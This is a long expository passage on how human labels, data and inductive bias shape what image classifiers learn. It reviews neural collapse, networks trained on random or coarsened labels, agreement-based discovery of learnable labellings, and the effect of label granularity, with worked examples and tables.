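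Adding another photograph can make the gradients for the two weights differ. Suppose the collection also contains a photograph of a cat on grass, labelled "cat", on which the grass unit has activity 1 and the ear unit 0. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.43 for this photograph, so the gradient is +0.43 for the weight from grass to "dog" and 0 for the weight from ears to "dog". Over the two photographs, the gradients add up to −0.48 for ears and −0.05 for grass. The next step therefore increases the weight from ears to "dog" about nine times as much as the weight from grass.

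The labels contributed to this because the network had to separate the two photographs to fit them. But someone also had to collect a photograph of a cat on grass, because without one, relying on grass would have lowered the loss just as well. The network's starting point also matters, because the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the unit's activity. If the grass unit had started with an activity of 2, the first photograph alone would have produced a gradient twice as large for its output weights.

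The labels set a minimum amount of information that the last hidden layer must retain. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) calls a representation sufficient if some output layer could make the best possible predictions from it. For example, two images might belong to a class with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95. If only the number of errors counts, the layer can represent them identically, since the best guess is the same for both. Under cross-entropy, it must represent them differently because the network has to output the probabilities themselves. A sufficient layer can still contain much more information than the labels require.

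### Why networks learn some distinctions first

Many features could lower the loss, and training does not develop them all at the same speed. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order for a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. An input x produces hidden activity h = W₁x and a prediction ŷ = W₂h, and the loss is the squared error. After each example the weights change by

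ΔW₁ = λW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ
ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ

where λ is a small step size. As before, the hidden layer receives the output error multiplied by the output weights. Averaging over all the examples gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

and a matching equation for W₂. Here τ sets the unit of time, Σˣ is the average of xxᵀ, and Σʸˣ is the average of yxᵀ. Each entry of Σʸˣ records how strongly one label goes with one input. This input-label correlation matrix is the only place where the labels enter.

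A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a contrast between items (v) to a contrast between labels (u), and its singular value s measures the link's strength. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the labels include "can move" and "has petals". One mode contrasts the animals with the plants. Weaker modes contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose.

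If the inputs are uncorrelated (Σˣ is the identity matrix) and the initial weights are tiny, each mode grows independently. Its strength a in the network obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This describes an S-shaped curve that rises from the small initial value a₀ to s in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a mode that is twice as strong needs roughly half the time. The growth compounds because each layer's weights multiply the error that reaches the other layer, and a stronger mode therefore enlarges its own error signal faster. A network without a hidden layer lacks this feedback and learns every mode at the same relative speed.

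A mode becomes strong when many items and many labels vary together. Saxe and colleagues studied a simple case with separate categories obscured by noise, and found a threshold of strength below which the network never learns a category. The threshold is low enough that, among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can learn a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties, even with a good deal of noise.

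### Changing the order by changing the labels

A small example shows what this implies for annotation. Suppose people label the same four items by answering four yes-or-no questions, coded as +1 and −1. The questions follow two patterns:

| Pattern of answers | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ornamental | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Labelling A has three questions that follow the animal pattern (is it an animal, can it move, does it have eyes) and one that follows the ornamental pattern. Labelling B has one question about animals and three that follow the ornamental pattern (is it ornamental, do people keep it at home, is it bred for its looks). With suitably scaled inputs, the pattern behind three questions has singular value √3 ≈ 1.73 and the other has 1. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives the following progress at time 3τ:

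| | Animal distinction | Ornamental distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling A | 95% | 29% |
| Labelling B | 29% | 95% |
| Either labelling, no hidden layer | 95% | 95% |

The items are the same throughout, so the labels alone reverse the order. The labels also change the hidden layer, where each mode has its own direction and an item's position along it is proportional to √a. At time 3τ, the network trained on labelling A spreads the items 2.4 times as far along the animal direction as along the ornamental one. After training is complete, the ratio is still 1.3. If annotators don't label ornament, that mode has a singular value of zero and its direction never develops.

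Labels have so much influence here largely because the inputs are assumed to be uncorrelated. Such inputs have no structure of their own, so the network can learn only from the labels that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. In photographs, however, animals already resemble one another.

The effect of this resemblance can be seen in ImageNet, whose one-hot labels contain no hierarchy. "Tabby cat" is as far from another kind of cat as it is from "fire engine". If the inputs were uncorrelated and the classes equally common, all the modes would be equally strong and the network would learn no distinction ahead of the others. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found that networks learn some distinctions well before others. They grouped the 1,000 classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and checked during ordinary training whether each prediction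 fell into the right group. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the training images, but took 64 passes to do so for random groups of the same sizes.

Malashin and colleagues suggest that related classes share visual features, so training strengthens those features more often. If so, the early split between animals and artefacts comes from the photographs rather than the labels, although people chose to make 398 of the classes animals. They saw the same pattern in three other architectures, in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and in a set of labelled texts.

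Classifiers also differ from the linear theory in their loss. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the method of Saxe and colleagues to cross-entropy, using specially constructed initial weights. While the weights are small, the modes still follow separate S-shaped curves. Later the softmax makes each mode's growth depend on all the others, and progress slows exponentially. The linear theory therefore describes early training better than late training.

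### Neural collapse

Late in training, labels seem to take over completely. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They examined three families of architecture on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and trained 480 networks in all. Four things happened together in the last hidden layer:

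- The representations of images with the same label converged towards their class average.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average and equal angles from one another, as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class lined up with the average of that class.
- The network's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest average.

Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1), so the angle approaches 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

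Complete collapse would leave only the label in the last layer. Two photographs of dogs would have the same representation, whatever the breed or background, and dogs would be no closer to cats than to trucks. Malashin and colleagues saw these relations between classes partly disappear. The correlation between distances in the network and distances in WordNet rose quickly, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined.

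The standard mathematical explanation also points to the labels. In the "unconstrained features model", the representation of each training image is a free variable that the optimiser can move anywhere, on the assumption that a large enough network could produce any representation. The representations then change according to

dH/dt = Wᵀ(Y − P)

where H, Y and P collect the representations, labels and predictions for all the images. This is the gradient derived above with its sign reversed. Garrod and colleagues proved that, from their special initial weights and with equally large classes, it always leads to the collapsed arrangement. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, used a squared-error version of the model and found that the class averages form arrangements reminiscent of the one-hot labels themselves.

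But the images do not appear in this equation, so the model cannot show any influence they might have. Tirer (2024) makes this criticism of the whole approach in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) include the data by analysing a three-layer network that computes its representations from the inputs. They proved that whenever the loss and its gradient are both small, images with the same label have nearly the same representation. Any small differences that remain could still be informative.

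### Airplanes labelled with dogs

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such differences by training a ResNet-18 on labels coarser than the classes in the images. To make the dataset, Coarse CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs according to their position in the class list: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The labels no longer distinguished airplanes from dogs, so if labels alone determine what a network represents, the two should end up with the same representation.

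By the usual measures, the network collapsed into five groups. Yang and colleagues then computed the average squared distance in the last layer between images from each pair of original classes. Early in training, only images of the same original class were close together. The two classes in each group moved together later, but at the end of training airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs. When they plotted each group separately, it split into two visible clusters, and still did after 1,000 passes through the data.

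Collapse and these clusters can coexist because the standard measure of collapse compares the spread within a label to the distance between labels. Suppose the centres of the five groups lie 10 units apart, the airplanes and dogs within one group lie 0.1 apart, and individual images scatter by 0.01. The spread within that group is tiny compared with the distance between groups, but a classifier could still easily separate the airplanes from the dogs.

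For Fine CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues did the opposite and randomly split each class in two, giving 20 labels. The two halves of "dog" do not differ visibly, so the network can fit these labels only by memorising individual photographs, as it would with random labels. Its representations first moved towards ten clusters and only later towards 20, and a trace of the original ten remained at the end. In both experiments, the structure of the images appeared before the structure of the labels, which agrees with the early split between animals and artefacts in ImageNet.

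### Recovering the ten classes

To measure how much of the original classes had survived in Coarse CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct them without using the original labels:

1. They took the last-layer representations of the training images in one merged pair.
2. They reduced these to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. They divided the points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
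4. After doing this for all five pairs, they used the ten clusters as labels for a linear probe on the full representations.
5. They tested the probe on the original ten classes, using new images.

The probe was right more than 93% of the time, nearly as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

The procedure relies on some outside knowledge. Yang and colleagues knew that each pair contained exactly two classes, but with real data people may not know how many kinds of thing share a label. They also used the true labels to decide which cluster was "airplane" and which was "dog", and reported the best match. This probably matters little, because there are only 32 ways to match two clusters in each of five pairs. A fairer objection is that the baseline should be about 50% rather than 10%, since a probe that knew the right pair could choose at random within it, though 93% is still far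 above that. t-SNE can exaggerate small gaps, but it cannot have invented the clusters, because the final probe worked on the original representations and succeeded on new images.

The result is strong evidence that labels alone don't determine what a representation contains. It is weaker evidence about what the network relies on. The network doesn't need to tell airplanes from dogs to produce its five outputs, but the two have so little in common that the easiest way to recognise "airplane or dog" is probably to detect each separately and combine the results. Yang and colleagues did not switch off any units to test whether the network relies on the distinction. The arbitrary pairing may also have made the original classes easier to recover, since the clusters blurred when merged classes looked alike, as crabs and lobsters do.

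Human choices also helped shape what Yang and colleagues call the intrinsic structure of the input. The photographs form ten groups partly because the makers of CIFAR-10 collected pictures of ten kinds of things. The experiment shows that a network can separate these groups without labels that identify them. An unsorted collection of photographs might not divide so neatly.

### When the finer structure disappears

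The result depended on the architecture. DenseNet behaved like ResNet, but the last layer of a VGG network never distinguished airplanes from dogs. Yang and colleagues do not explain this difference. ResNet and DenseNet both have connections that skip layers, which VGG lacks, but other differences could also be responsible. The images and labels were the same in every case, so the network's inductive bias must have determined whether the distinction survived. The strength of the effect also varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

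They also proved that the structure can survive in a small artificial case. The data came from four well-separated clusters, two for each label, and the network had one trained hidden layer. After a limited period of training, examples from the same cluster were much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires many more input dimensions than examples and very small initial weights, so it does not show that the effect is common.

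Training for longer can also erase distinctions that a network has already learned. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels instead of the original 100. They used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes others apart. The accuracy of a linear probe for the original 100 classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, then dropped to 26% by the end of training, while accuracy on the 20 broad labels did not fall. Adding an unsupervised contrastive term, which also separates individual images, raised the probe's final accuracy to 41%.

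This looks like the opposite of the result for airplanes and dogs, but the two experiments used different loss functions and differed in how similar the merged classes were, and either could explain the different results. Xue and colleagues also analysed a linear model of their case. They proved that some solutions with the lowest possible loss keep the finer distinction on new examples, while others do not. The solution with the smallest weights does not keep it. They conjecture that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions. If so, the training method causes the finer distinction to disappear, although the labels allow it.

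Collapse on training images may not extend to new ones. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved while collapse progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 that collapses on the training images of CIFAR-10 does not collapse on the test images. It also describes settings where stronger collapse in training goes with worse performance on new images or new tasks. Collapse on training images is therefore poor evidence that the network has discarded everything except the label.

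A network trained at a very large scale can still represent distinctions that are absent from its labels. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 214 million images of organisms to match each image with the organism's name and place in the biological taxonomy. The labels did not include sex or life stage, but the network represented both, along directions nearly at right angles to the differences between species. The sexes and life stages became easier to separate as the training set grew. The network also arranged Darwin's finches by beak size. Gu and colleagues credit this to the taxonomy, which groups related species together, but they did not train a network on the same images with a different grouping, so the images themselves could explain it.

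## Human labellings among all the labellings a network can learn

The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 photographs in ten classes, so there are 10^50,000 possible ways to label it, and people chose one of them. If networks could learn only labellings that make sense to people, that alone might explain why many network features are recognisable. If networks can learn many others just as well, annotators are selecting among the distinctions a network could draw.

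### What networks learn from random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can fit labels unrelated to the images. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class, kept these labels fixed, and trained a small version of Inception with its usual settings. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, as it did with the real labels. On new images its accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing, compared with 85.8% after training on the real labels. A larger Inception network fitted random labels on ImageNet with 95.2% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the over 1.6 million in their small Inception.

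Success on the training images is therefore no evidence that the labels make sense. What a network learns from human labels, unlike what it learns from random ones, carries over to new images.

Networks also memorise individual images when the labels are real. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's real labels. At the same time, they trained a single linear layer to predict a random label for each image from the transformer's last hidden layer. The random labels could not influence the transformer. By the end of training, the linear layer predicted about 70% of them correctly. It predicted almost none when attached after the first layer, or to an untrained network.

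Training on random labels can speed up later learning, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* traces part of this benefit to the first layer. Small patches of photographs vary mostly in a few typical ways, called principal components. The paper proves that, for normally distributed inputs, training on random labels makes the first layer's weights vary along the same components as the data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, this alignment also occurred with real labels, probably because a 3 × 3 pixel patch is almost unrelated to the class of the whole image. The team then computed starting weights for three layers of a small network from the images alone. After 100 training steps on real labels, the network's test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the lead had shrunk to three percentage points.

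Training on random labels can harm later layers. In some settings, many of their units stopped responding once the labels changed, which slowed further learning. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared representations by checking whether images that are neighbours in one are also neighbours in another. By this measure, hidden layers trained on random labels contained less information than layers with random weights. Moderate label noise, by contrast, hardly affected the hidden layers of large networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers have a much higher rank after training on random labels, meaning that their weights use more independent directions.

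### Closure with shuffled labels

A more specific test concerns closure, the human tendency to see a complete figure where parts of its outline are missing. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) showed networks complete triangles, triangles reduced to three aligned corners, and the same corners turned out of alignment. They measured closure as

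C = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete)

where s is the cosine similarity between the network's representations of two pictures. The complete triangle always had a different orientation from the fragments it was compared with, so overlapping pixels could not produce the effect.

| Training of the Inception network | Closure |
|---|---|
| ImageNet with real labels | strong |
| ImageNet with shuffled labels | weaker, but above zero |
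| No training | weaker, but above zero |
| ImageNet with shuffled pixels | none |
| White noise with random classes | none |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the structure of the images produces some closure and that real labels strengthen it. The second conclusion is better supported. The untrained network also showed some closure, so the architecture could account for what remained after training on shuffled labels. However, training on white noise removed the effect, so natural images at least helped to preserve it. Shuffled labels may also weaken closure, because training on them favours features that unrelated images share by chance. If so, the difference in closure between real and shuffled labels overstates how much real labels add to the effect of the images.

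### Measuring whether a labelling can be learned

Random labels are an extreme case. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, asked which other labellings networks can learn and apply to new images. Test accuracy is awkward for this purpose because a newly invented labelling of the training images has no correct answers for the test images. They instead trained two networks on the same labels, with different random choices in training, and checked whether the two gave the same answers on new images. The agreement score of a labelling ℓ is

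AS(ℓ) = average over w₁, w₂ and x of [f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two networks trained on ℓ, x is a test image, and the bracket equals 1 if the predictions match and 0 otherwise. With two equally common classes, unrelated predictions give a score of about 0.5.

If networks trained on a two-class labelling have an average test accuracy of a, their agreement is at least 2a − 1, so 95% accuracy guarantees agreement of at least 0.90. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because two networks can agree and both be wrong. It shows only that the training labels lead different networks to a consistent rule, which may not be the one people had in mind.

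Atanov and colleagues made 20 human labellings of CIFAR-10 by dividing its ten classes into two groups of five in different ways. They also made 20 random labellings of the same images. A ResNet-18 fitted all of them perfectly on 45,000 training images. On 5,000 new images, agreement was high for the human labellings and close to 0.5 for the random ones. The same gap appeared with a vision transformer and with a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without convolutions. Because the random labellings were a fair sample of all possible ones, labellings with high agreement must be a very small fraction of the total, though that fraction could still contain an enormous number of labellings.

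### Searching for other labellings

To find some of them, Atanov and colleagues trained an additional network, here called the labeller, whose only job was to invent labels:

1. The labeller gives each training image a probability of belonging to class 1.
2. Two new networks with different starting weights train on these labels for 50 steps.
3. A program measures how much the two networks disagree on images they have not yet trained on.
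4. It works backwards through all 50 steps to calculate how each weight of the labeller affected the disagreement, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and starts again.

Repeating the search from different starting points tended to give the same labelling, so Atanov and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the results apart. They then took 32 labellings from the search, and two of these matched on 51% of the images on average. The lowest possible value is 50%, because swapping the names of the two classes doesn't count as a difference. When they trained pairs of networks to completion on these labellings, the two networks in a pair agreed about as much as pairs trained on the human labellings.

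Some of the discovered labellings followed colour. One separated images with blue sky or water from orange images. Many had no obvious theme. Most human labellings had no close counterpart among the discovered ones, although the search was not designed to find every labelling with high agreement.

A network with random weights was an even simpler source of learnable labellings. Atanov and colleagues ranked the images by such a network's output and split the ranking in the middle. Other networks learned these labels with agreement of about 0.85, comparable to that for human labellings, although nobody had chosen the labels for their meaning and no training had shaped them. The labels probably suit other networks because a network of the same design produced them, which makes this a clear case of inductive bias.

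Including these additional labellings also makes architectures appear less similar. On human labellings alone, the agreement scores of ResNet-18 and the perceptron had a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that the two learn the same kinds of distinctions. When Atanov and colleagues included the labellings they had found with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17. Researchers who test networks only on human categories can therefore overestimate how much the networks have in common.

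The human labellings in this comparison combine human classes at random, so one group might contain airplanes, frogs and horses, which a person would hardly call a natural grouping. Atanov and colleagues suspect that such groupings explain their result on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, where the discovered labellings scored above 0.8 and the human ones below 0.65. Random grouping there can put closely related classes on opposite sides. The result therefore doesn't show that discovered labellings are easier for networks to learn than a sensible human one, such as animals against vehicles.

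### The green pixel

Networks can learn distinctions that are far from anything people notice. Atanov and colleagues constructed one such labelling by hand, dividing CIFAR-10 images into two equally large classes according to whether the green value of the pixel at a fixed position was above a threshold. The agreement score was about 0.98, and a network trained on these labels classified 96% of new images correctly.

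Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so the network might have relied on the general colour of the area around the chosen pixel. To check, Atanov and colleagues replaced every other pixel with random noise, and accuracy hardly changed. When they randomised only the chosen pixel, accuracy dropped to 50%. The network therefore relied on one of the 3,072 numbers that describe an image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each).

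The rule is easy to state, and someone who knew it could apply it with a colour picker. A network can also learn it from labelled examples. But people who saw only those examples would find cats, ships and trucks in both classes and would probably conclude that the labels were random, though Atanov and colleagues did not test this with participants.

The example depends on the images being small and on how the network was trained. Researchers often shift or crop training images at random, which would move the chosen pixel each time and probably make the labelling much harder to learn. This data augmentation can therefore rule out some non-human distinctions before any labels do.

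### When two labellings compete

A network that can learn a strange labelling won't necessarily rely on the same pattern when people supply the labels. Atanov and colleagues tested this with what they call an adversarial split, which divides a dataset into training and test images without changing any image or label. Suppose a human labelling separates animals from vehicles, and a discovered one separates orange images from blue ones. The training set contains only orange animals and blue vehicles, on which the two labellings match, and the test set contains only blue animals and orange vehicles. Either distinction fits the training labels perfectly, so the network's predictions on the test set show which one it relies on.

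For tasks with many classes, they divided the classes into two groups and made the second labelling predict the group. They compared each adversarial split with a random one of about the same size:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Source of the second labelling | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ten classes | search | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | blond hair or not | random network | 94% | 42% |
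| ImageNet | object classes | random network | 59% | 29% |

On CelebA, the networks' predictions matched hair colour on 42% of the test images and the random network's labelling on the other 58%. On CIFAR-10, a network that chose between the two groups using only the second labelling would get every test image wrong, so an accuracy of 41% means that the networks still made considerable use of what the human labels describe.

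Atanov and colleagues then paired ten discovered and four human labellings of CIFAR-10 in every combination. When one labelling had a clearly higher agreement score, the network's test predictions tended to match that labelling, whether or not it was human. When the scores were close, the predictions matched neither. Networks trained on the same split still mostly agreed with one another in these cases, so they must have learned a third distinction that also fitted the training labels.

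This makes the agreement score a useful predictor of what a network will rely on, but Atanov and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that distinctions that are easy to learn produce high agreement, and networks also rely on them when several distinctions fit the labels. In these experiments, the human labels ruled out an enormous number of distinctions, and the network's inductive bias seems to have determined which of the remaining ones it learned.

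### Human labellings in networks that have already learned from images

The search found labellings closer to human ones when Atanov and colleagues repeated it with a labeller that received features from SimCLR instead of raw pixels. SimCLR is a contrastive learning method whose training randomly alters images, including their colours, so its features contain less information about colour. One of the new labellings grouped vehicles together across different backgrounds.

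The networks that learned the new labellings still started from random weights and saw the original pixels. The human-like labellings must therefore have been learnable all along, and SimCLR only made the search more likely to reach them. The change required no human labels, but the people who chose the alterations had decided that colour should not matter.

*The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky and Brbić, 2023) tried to recover human labels without seeing any, by searching for labellings that are easy to learn from the features of two different pretrained networks. Gadetsky and Brbić reasoned that a quirk of one network is unlikely to recur in the other, while a human category should be easy to separate in both. Across the labellings that their method, HUME, generated on CIFAR-10, the error it minimises had a correlation of 0.93 with distance from the human labels. Using two networks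 trained without labels, HUME assigned 88.4% of test images to the right class, compared with 89.5% for a linear probe trained with the human labels on one network's features. On the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, HUME reached 55.5% and the probe 72.5%. On ImageNet, HUME reached 51.1%.

In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) raised the ImageNet figure to 72.9% by searching for labellings whose classes a linear classifier can separate by the widest margin, using features from DINOv2 and CLIP. With a smaller version of CLIP, the method recovered the labels of 99.7% of images in a set of flower species, but only 32.6% in a set of car models and 25.3% in a set of aircraft models. Only some human categories therefore match the clearest divisions in the features.

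These results are the best evidence that human distinctions are special among those a network can learn, but the results still depended on a good deal of human input. People specified the number of classes for both methods and built the datasets of photographs around those classes. CLIP had also learned from human captions.

Both methods also consider a much narrower range of labellings than Atanov and colleagues did, since every candidate must be a simple function of features that a pretrained network already computes. The green-pixel labelling would probably not qualify. Gadetsky and colleagues kept the labeller simple partly because, they warned, a deeper one might find spurious patterns like those in *Task Discovery*. Human categories therefore stand out among the distinctions that a network represents clearly after seeing many photographs. An untrained network can learn many more distinctions,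 and a particular labelling rules out only those that don't fit it.

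## How the number and choice of categories changes the features

"Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are all correct labels for a photograph of a Dalmatian. Label granularity is how finely a set of labels divides the data. Many of the networks that people have searched for recognisable features were trained on ImageNet, whose labels are unusually fine. Training on the same photographs with coarser categories, or with the photographs grouped differently into the same number of categories, would have rewarded different distinctions.

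### What a finer label adds to the loss

A network trained on breeds also gives a probability for "dog", which is the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds. Write pᵢ for the probability of the correct breed and p_dog for that sum. The loss on one image is then

−log pᵢ = −log p_dog − log(pᵢ / p_dog)

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to split the loss for fine labels into the loss the network would have had with the label "dog" and a penalty for confusing breeds.

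Suppose a network assigns an image of a Dalmatian probabilities of 0.3 for "Dalmatian", 0.5 for "poodle" and 0.2 for "Persian cat". With the label "Dalmatian", the loss is 1.20, of which 0.22 comes from giving the two dog breeds a total probability of only 0.8, and 0.98 from how that 0.8 is split between them. If training raises "Dalmatian" to 0.7 and lowers "poodle" to 0.1, the first part stays at 0.22 and the second falls to 0.13. With the label "dog", the loss has only the first part, so distinguishing the breeds does not reduce it. The network may still learn to distinguish them for other reasons, like the network that separated airplanes from dogs even though they shared a label.

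### Why common features crowd out rare ones

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) worked out a simplified case in which coarse labels cause a network to miss finer features. Each image consists of patches and belongs to one of two broad classes, such as dogs and cats. Each broad class has k subclasses, such as breeds. In a typical image, some patches show a feature common to the broad class, about as many show a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. The network has one layer of hidden units that scan the patches, and each output sums the activity of its own group of units.

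At the start of training, random weights make a few units respond slightly to each feature, about equally for all features. If pictures of 50 breeds are all labeled "dog", every picture strengthens the units for the feature that all dogs share, but only one in 50 strengthens the units for a Dalmatian's spots. The units for the shared feature therefore grow about 50 times as fast. Once they are strong enough to classify the training images, the error p − y is close to zero and learning almost stops for all units. The response to spots therefore stays at about a fiftieth of the response to the shared feature.

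Breed labels change these proportions. The output for "Dalmatian" has its own units, and spots appear in pictures of Dalmatians as often as the common feature does, so the responses to the two features grow at similar speeds.

Hong and colleagues proved how this affects the error rate on new images as the number of values per patch becomes very large. On easy images, which contain both kinds of feature, the error rate approaches zero with either fine or coarse labels. Hard images lack the common feature and contain distracting noise and faint traces of the other class's common feature. The error rate on hard images approaches zero with fine labels, but with coarse labels it stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training.

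The proof assumes that all the training images are easy, that the features are equally strong and uncorrelated, and that classes do not share hidden units. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions exaggerate the effect. Two other assumptions matter more for annotation. The first is that every fine label corresponds to a visible feature, so the theorem gives no reason to split classes at random. The second is that each broad class has a feature that all its members share. Airplanes and dogs share very little, so a network that has to recognise "airplane or dog" can't rely on a common feature. This probably explains why merging those two classes did so little damage, while merging many similar breeds could do a lot.

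### When finer labels improve accuracy

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things with a biological taxonomy. They first trained a ResNet-34 on one of several labellings of 500,000 images, then trained it further to sort pictures into the same 11 broad groups. For each kind of labelling, the table gives the number of classes that produced the lowest error. It also includes the finest level of the taxonomy.

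| Labels in the first stage | Classes | Error on the 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 groups themselves | 11 | 5.25% |
| Taxonomy | 1,103 | 4.79% |
| Taxonomy, finest level | 6,485 | 4.84% |
| Clusters of CLIP features, formed within each group | 22 | 5.14% |
| Clusters of CLIP features, formed across all images | 44 | 5.42% |
| Random classes | 1,408 | 6.10% |

This comparison of human and machine-derived categories comes close to one that could isolate the contribution of human judgement, and the human categories did better. They beat the best clusters by only 0.35 percentage points, though, and the 11 groups come from the same taxonomy, which favours the human categories. CLIP's features also reflect human captions.

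Finer labels stop helping when each class has too few images. When Hong and colleagues used clustering to split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 2,000 or more, accuracy on the original classes did not improve.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, found that the benefit of training on fine labels depends on how people group the fine classes. They trained networks on either fine or coarse labels and tested both on the coarse task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine classes in 20 groups, accuracy was 85.0% with either set of labels. On only the animals in CIFAR-100, training on 50 fine classes instead of ten groups raised coarse accuracy from 81.4% to 83.4%. On CIFAR-10, fine labels raised accuracy at telling animals from vehicles by 0.8 points. When Chen and colleagues instead put both animals and vehicles in each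 group, the gain rose to as much as 2.8 points.

The fine labels also had to be consistent to help. Chen and colleagues randomised some of the fine labels while keeping every image in its coarse class. When each label had a 10% chance of being randomised, the 0.8-point gain for animals and vehicles became a 0.3-point loss. The number of classes was the same, so having more outputs cannot explain the original gain.

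Pirovano and colleagues attribute the effect of grouping to what they call boundary redundancy. A network that separates animals from vehicles does not need the boundary between cats and dogs, so learning it is extra work. If one group contains cats and trucks and the other contains dogs and cars, the boundary between cats and dogs is part of the task. In their experiments with small networks that had one hidden layer, fine labels consistently improved accuracy on a mixed grouping of this kind but never on animals against vehicles.

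One experiment varied redundancy directly, using points on concentric circles that alternated between two coarse classes. When every circle had its own fine label, training on fine labels was never worse than training on coarse ones. The benefit of fine labels shrank the more they cut across the circles.

The result for animals and vehicles conflicts with the gain Chen and colleagues measured. Their network had 11 million weights, and Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels generally help more when a network has many weights per training image. A small network may have to give up accuracy on the coarse task to learn the fine one. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because the trend reversed in AlexNet, the largest network they tested.

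All these studies measure accuracy. They support the idea that finer labels lead networks to learn additional useful features, but they do not identify those features or test whether people recognise them.

### Everyday categories and human similarity judgements

People usually call a Dalmatian a dog, and psychologists call everyday categories like "dog" basic-level. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with one trained on 308 basic-level categories that covered the same images. People rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures. Similarities computed from the network trained on the original categories explained 38% of the variance in these ratings, and those from the network trained on basic-level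 categories explained 57%.

The second network also separated natural from artificial things, although its labels did not include that distinction. Another test was based on experiments in which people learn a new word, such as "dax", from a few examples. The networks saw pictures of one breed of dog as examples of the new word. The network trained on the 1,000 narrow categories hardly extended the word to other breeds, while the networks trained with basic-level labels extended it more readily, as people do.

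Peterson and colleagues downloaded the first network pretrained but trained the second themselves, so the training methods may have differed, which weakens the comparison. They also note that, in earlier work, a different network trained on the narrow categories matched the ratings about as well as their basic-level network.

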